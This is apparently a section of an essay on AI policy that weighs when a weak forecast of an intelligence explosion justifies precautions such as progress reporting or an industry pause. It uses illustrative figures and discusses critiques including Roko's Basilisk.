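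### Acting on a forecast without believing it

Whether to believe a forecast depends on the evidence alone, but whether to take a precaution also depends on how bad the event would be, how well the precaution works and how much time, money or effort it takes. Yudkowsky remarks that Fermi would have endangered the students around him in Chicago if he had just assumed the neutron count would keep behaving as before. Fermi's team put control rods in the reactor and removed them slowly, which took little time.

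Precautions against an intelligence explosion vary widely in cost. Suppose the forecaster who put the probability of an explosion at 0.2 thinks half of all explosions would end in disaster, which makes the chance of disaster 10%. Suppose also that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Requiring companies to report their progress to a regulator might cost 1 unit and reduce the risk by a tenth, which would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 1%. A long pause that cost 150 units and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 30%. A 10% forecast therefore justifies the reporting requirement but not the pause.

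The figures are invented, but a weak forecast can still justify a precaution with small downsides and not one with large ones. Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. To justify this, they have to show more than their dates. They also have to show that companies could not control the systems they forecast and that a pause would give people time to fix this. They do argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

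Precautions can do harm even when they seem to require little sacrifice. Thorstad says that belief in the singularity hypothesis helped to shift charitable giving away from global health and development. High stakes also don't settle which action to take. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first, so the same forecast may lead one government to slow down and another to race.

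Critics of precaution reply more generally that it invites action on any frightening story. If high stakes can make up for missing evidence, anyone can strengthen the case for action by describing a greater harm, which takes no evidence. A danger with a one-in-a-million chance outranks one with a 10% chance if its harm is more than 100,000 times as great.

An extreme example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who did not help to create it. Someone who took this seriously might start working on AI, but a machine that punishes the people who did help is just as easy to imagine. There is no evidence for either, so the two fears cancel out.

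This reply is a good reason to reject stories whose probability nobody can support, but it doesn't justify dismissing every unprecedented danger. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely partly on measurements that could have come out differently, such as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Before paying for a precaution, a government can ask for a probability that doesn't rise just because the stakes do, evidence that favours this danger over its opposite, and a reason to think the precaution would work. It can also set a date to review the precaution, so that it doesn't keep paying after the forecast has failed.

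A plan also has to allow for the forecast being wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but calls it a clear mistake to assume there is no meaningful chance of superintelligence that year. It rejects plans that assume there is more time, as well as plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer.
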